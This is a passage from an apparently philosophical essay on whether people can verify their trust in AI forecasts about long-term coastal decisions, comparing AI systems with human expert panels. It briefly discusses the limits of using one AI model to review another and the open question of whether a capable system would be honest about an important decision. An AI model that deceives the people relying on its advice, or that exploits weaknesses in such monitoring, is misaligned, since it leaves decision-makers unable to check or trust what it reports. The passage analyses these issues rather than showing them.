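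The same problem affects the use of AI to check AI. Redwood Research found that having a separate copy of a model review its work helps but has systematic limitations. In the coastal case, even a somewhat less accurate model based on wave physics would provide a better second opinion than another neural network trained on the same storm records.

### Whether human experts do any better

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that human experts would fail many of these tests too. Hydrologists have employers and careers to think about, and most studied the same textbooks. The panel in version A doesn't have 300 resolved fifty-year forecasts either. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers predictions about politics and economics that 284 experts made over about two decades. On average, their predictions were less accurate than those of simple statistical rules that extrapolated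 past trends.

People can also test AI systems in ways they can't test a person. Engineers can ask a system the same question a thousand times, change one fact, or tell it that the client wants the opposite result. A hydrologist would remember the earlier questions and soon guess that it was a test. If a company allowed such tests, outsiders might learn more about its system's biases than they could about the panel's.

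This reply works against anyone who rejects AI advice only because nobody has verified it on fifty-year questions, because by that standard the voters in version A should also reject the panel. But the lack of testing for both forecasts could equally be a reason to trust the panel less, so it isn't enough to show that anyone should trust the AI system.

The panel's forecast also has support that doesn't depend on the panel's record with long forecasts, because it follows from claims about waves, sea level and concrete that other hydrologists can test separately. If one claim is wrong, they can work out how much of the forecast still holds. The voters in version B have only the system's overall performance on a different kind of question as evidence.

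Human errors are also usually more local. If a hydrologist in one country misjudges shallow bays, a colleague elsewhere may not. But fifty governments that consult the same AI system may all make the same mistake about shallow bays at once, leaving none of them a better decision to learn from. Human experts can also conform to each other's views, so the difference is one of degree, though it could be large.

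### What could be verified, and what has been

This evidence does not show that trust in AI is unverifiable in principle. A storm forecast is true or false whoever makes it, and Anderson's and Lange's tests can be adapted to a machine. Some obstacles would remain even with perfect access. A country may face a decision so unusual that no one can ever collect 300 similar cases, and no measurement can show how much an old harbour town ought to count. Both obstacles affect human advisers too. Voters can still test whether a recommendation responds to the priorities they state.

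Much of the trust that premise 3 requires is still unverified, though. Outsiders can't yet establish that a highly capable system would be honest about an important decision, and they see only the evidence that companies allow them to see. Legislators could give evaluators a right of access like the one bank examiners have, and researchers could develop better tests. The Redwood Research proposal to let AI systems make strategic decisions would need this progress sooner than the coast does, because its systems would act as well as advise.

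For some questions, people can already check whether trust in an AI's answer is warranted. They can check a proof with Lean, compare a hurricane forecast with the weather a few days later, and ask cryptographers to study an attack on a code. Advice about goals usually mixes such questions with others that nobody can check yet, so the ministry could ask the AI system to separate them. Surveyors could check its figures for the height of each town, accountants could check the cost of the move, and officials could compare its forecasts for the next few winters with readings from the harbour gauge. Voters could then have warranted trust in those parts of the advice. They would still lack it for the claim that the walls will fail within a few decades, unless hydrologists could confirm that claim by their own method.
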